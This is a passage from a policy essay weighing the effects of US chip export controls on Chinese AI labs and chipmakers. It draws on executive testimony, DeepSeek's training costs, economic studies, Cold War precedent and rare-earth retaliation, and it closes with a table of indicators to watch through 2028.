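Some of the most direct testimony so far about the controls' effects concerns the November rule. Two days after BIS announced it, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

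Moonshot also expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab that is about four months behind at each release would then fall 16 months behind before the next one, instead of ten. The national gap would grow less, because other Chinese labs would release models in the meantime.

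Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation and thought the new US rule could push the launch into 2027. By that account, both are slowing the model, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay comes from each.

Lau's statement deserves some weight because he was giving investors bad news and tied it to a specific rule. The Moonshot forecast is weaker evidence because its sources are anonymous and the lab may be exaggerating its chip shortage to get help from Beijing or to excuse a late model. American companies are waiting for chips too, so Chinese complaints about compute don't by themselves show how much of the shortage the controls caused, though Feith treats them as a sign that the controls are having an effect.

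The same executives were less worried about running models than about training them. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could handle the company's inference. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but he doesn't expect production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. He also suggested growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30 and 45 percent, then recover to 50 percent or more by 2028.

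Both companies need to reassure shareholders, and praising Chinese chips doesn't hurt their standing with the Chinese government. Still, if Mitchell is right, the rule will delay new Chinese models much more than it limits the use of existing ones. That would satisfy people who want a lead in model capability but disappoint those worried about surveillance.

### DeepSeek's chips and costs

In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded many investors that advanced chips mattered less than they had thought, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. The most widely quoted figure was $5.576 million, the published cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours amount to 58 days of training on about 2,000 chips.

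The figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. Together those chips have the processing power of about 28,000 H100s, so the final training run would have used about 7 percent of the total. The $1.63 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because the servers were available for other work before and after.

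SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources. The H100s matter most, because it was never legal to sell them to China and DeepSeek would have good reason to hide them. But for V3, the evidence favours DeepSeek's account. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst, pointed out that many of V3's methods are ideal for chips with slow links between them, the H800's main weakness.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats V3 and R1 as examples of Chinese innovation under constraint. That is partly true, but the constraint was mild because the H800 had all the H100's processing power.

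Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that labs such as DeepSeek are using better methods to work around hardware limits. How much that helps them depends on who else has the methods. Suppose one lab has 10,000 chips and its rival has 50,000, and someone finds a way to triple what each chip can do. If both labs use it, the rival still has five times as much computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies soon began adapting them. A secret improvement would narrow the gap, but only until the rival found it too.

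Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. If they keep tripling what each chip can do every year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today will take about 11,000 in two years. Controls can therefore delay a particular ability but can't withhold it for good. A lab still needs chips to run the model once it has millions of users, and DeepSeek has turned to Huawei for those. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* describes engineers from both companies preparing V4 for Huawei's chips before the model's launch. Accounts of which chips trained V4 conflict.

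### Studies of Chinese companies

Economists can better estimate what would have happened without export controls by comparing companies that lost access to American goods with similar companies that didn't. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the most careful studies, examines an older rule. In 2006 Washington proposed restricting sales to China of 77 kinds of goods with possible military uses, but it dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. Using data up to 2013, the study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

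Imports of the restricted goods fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers didn't make up for the lost American sales. Affected firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods.

This is evidence that controls can stimulate research in the target country. But officials did not choose the dropped goods at random. They considered military value and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere, and both could affect how firms responded. Patents also measure effort better than success, since a firm can file many without making a good substitute. And most of the goods covered by the 2007 rule were surely easier to copy than an EUV machine.

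Findings conflict on whether the Entity List leads sanctioned companies to spend more on research. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that listing raised both research spending and patent applications. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned firms with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. Neither study is a firm basis for policy, because they cover nearly the same years and reach different results.

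Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at the firms' size instead, using data on public and private companies from 2012 to 2024. Being put on the export control list cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency. The true damage to China may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't see whether these firms had moved business into new companies that weren't on the list.

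Chinese suppliers may gain what the listed firms lose. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that after a listing, Chinese suppliers' shares did 3.48 percent better than expected, while American suppliers' shares did 2.93 percent worse.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre, is the study that deals most directly with the chip controls. It uses monthly trade data for 32 categories of goods from January 2017 to August 2024. American controls cut American chip exports to China by 21 percent. They also raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year, and the EU's by 139 percent. Some of this increase was probably stockpiling by factories that expected Dutch and Japanese controls to follow, and the trade categories are too broad to separate the most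 advanced machines from ordinary ones. Even so, on this evidence China bought more European and Japanese equipment than it would have without the controls.

### Earlier controls

During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. They limited the speed of the computers that Western companies could sell to the bloc. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, and the first copies appeared around 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the original. Soviet computing was still far behind when the Soviet Union collapsed.

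Supporters of controls can count that as a success, but this claim has the same counterfactual problem. Soviet factories faced little competition and had little reason to want better computers, so they would probably have lagged anyway. China, by contrast, has fiercely competing private labs and customers eager for their products. CoCom did have a list agreed among the allies, which Washington still lacks for chipmaking equipment. Restricted goods still got through, most famously when Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

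In the 1990s the US government limited the speed of computers that companies could sell to China without a licence, and repeatedly had to raise the limit. For civilian buyers it rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in the mid-1990s to 190 billion in 2002, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. A fixed limit on AI chips will also become outdated and have to be raised if China can get faster chips from its own factories or from another country. Until then, a fixed limit grows stricter in practice, because the chips below it fall further behind the best ones.

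### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Beijing's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The sums were growing before the October 2022 controls, which supports the view that Beijing was going to build its own industry anyway. But Washington had already cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for several months in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so only the 2014 round came before US restrictions. The timing can therefore show that Beijing had the goal early, but not how much it would have spent without those restrictions.

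Feith has a better argument. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to spur it on. Older types of chip, which the controls mostly don't cover, fit the same pattern. China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now accounts for about half the world total, according to CSIS. However, some of the buyers were hedging against future controls, so American policy had some influence here too.

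The clearest change after 2022 was among Chinese chip buyers. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared only in January 2024. Subsidies had not persuaded Chinese labs to give up Nvidia. Lau now expects every Chinese company to depend on domestic chips, and he thinks the controls will "speed up" the industry.

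Market share is a poor measure of the controls' effect, though. Suppose China buys 90 foreign chips and makes ten. If controls cut the foreign chips to 20 and domestic output doubles to 20, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 percent, while the country's total supply falls from 100 chips to 40. TrendForce's projection of a 50 percent domestic share in 2026 could therefore reflect either a thriving industry or a severe shortage.

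I think the chip controls have increased demand for Chinese chips while the equipment and memory controls have held back supply. If so, critics are right that Washington gave Huawei a captive market, but Huawei can't yet fill it, as supporters say. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* called that timeline "not credible" for the most advanced chips but possibly achievable for older components and packaging.

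### Rare earths and retaliation

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. This lets it impose export controls of its own, which it has used to win concessions on chips.

- **December 2024:** One day after BIS restricted HBM, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips.
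- **April 2025:** Two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began to require licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford briefly stopped work at a factory in Chicago.
- **July 2025:** After talks in which Beijing agreed to speed up its licences, Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. It also let Nvidia resume H20 sales, which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked to the agreement on magnets.
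- **September to November 2025:** BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies that a listed firm owned by half or more. Ten days later Beijing added five rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as Washington does with chips. Each side then suspended its new rules for a year.

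The chip controls are not to blame for all of this. Beijing introduced its rare-earth licences in April 2025 in response to a tariff, and Nvidia's lobbying helped to reopen H20 sales to China. But Washington clearly gave up one chip measure, the Affiliates Rule, under threat. Feith points out that this reopened a basic way around the Entity List, since restricted firms can again buy through subsidiaries that BIS hasn't listed individually. Officials planning a new control should therefore weigh what Beijing could withhold in response and how long American factories could manage without it.

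Beijing's leverage may also shrink with use. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas spurred new supplies and more innovation in other countries. Chinese controls should encourage the United States to make its own magnets if American controls have the same effect on Chinese chipmaking. But new refineries take years to build, and Washington made its concessions within weeks or months.

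### Signs to watch by the end of 2028

The November rule offers a better test than anything before it, because it hits some Chinese labs harder than others. If labs that relied on rented chips slow down while labs with more chips of their own keep their pace, the rule is the likeliest reason. These signs would help to show whether the controls as a whole are working:

| Sign | If the controls are working | If they are not |
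|---|---|---|
| Gap on Epoch's index on the day of a major Chinese release | Above eight months, twice running | Still four to six months |
| Moonshot's next major model after Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October 2027 or later | Around April 2027 |
| Best model trained only on Chinese chips | More than a year behind the American frontier | Within six months of it |
| Huawei's output in 2028 using Chinese memory | About 1 million H100-equivalents or fewer | Several million |
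| Price of renting an Nvidia chip in China | Well above the price elsewhere, and rising | Close to the price elsewhere |

The thresholds are my own judgement, except for the Moonshot dates and the one-million figure for Huawei, which come from the forecasts described earlier. A Chinese model that came close to the American ones but was trained on smuggled Blackwells would belong in neither column, because it would suggest weak enforcement rather than Chinese self-sufficiency.

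The gap could also change for reasons unrelated to the controls. It would shrink if American labs slowed down for safety work, as Amodei proposes, and grow if they got better at blocking distillation. The rental price of chips is harder to misread. Prices outside China showed a hint of movement in November, when Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times put the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 at $7.19 late that month, down 7 percent from the end of October. If the price inside China climbs over the next two years, its labs have money but can't find chips. If it stays low while they cut back, Wright was correct to worry more about their finances.
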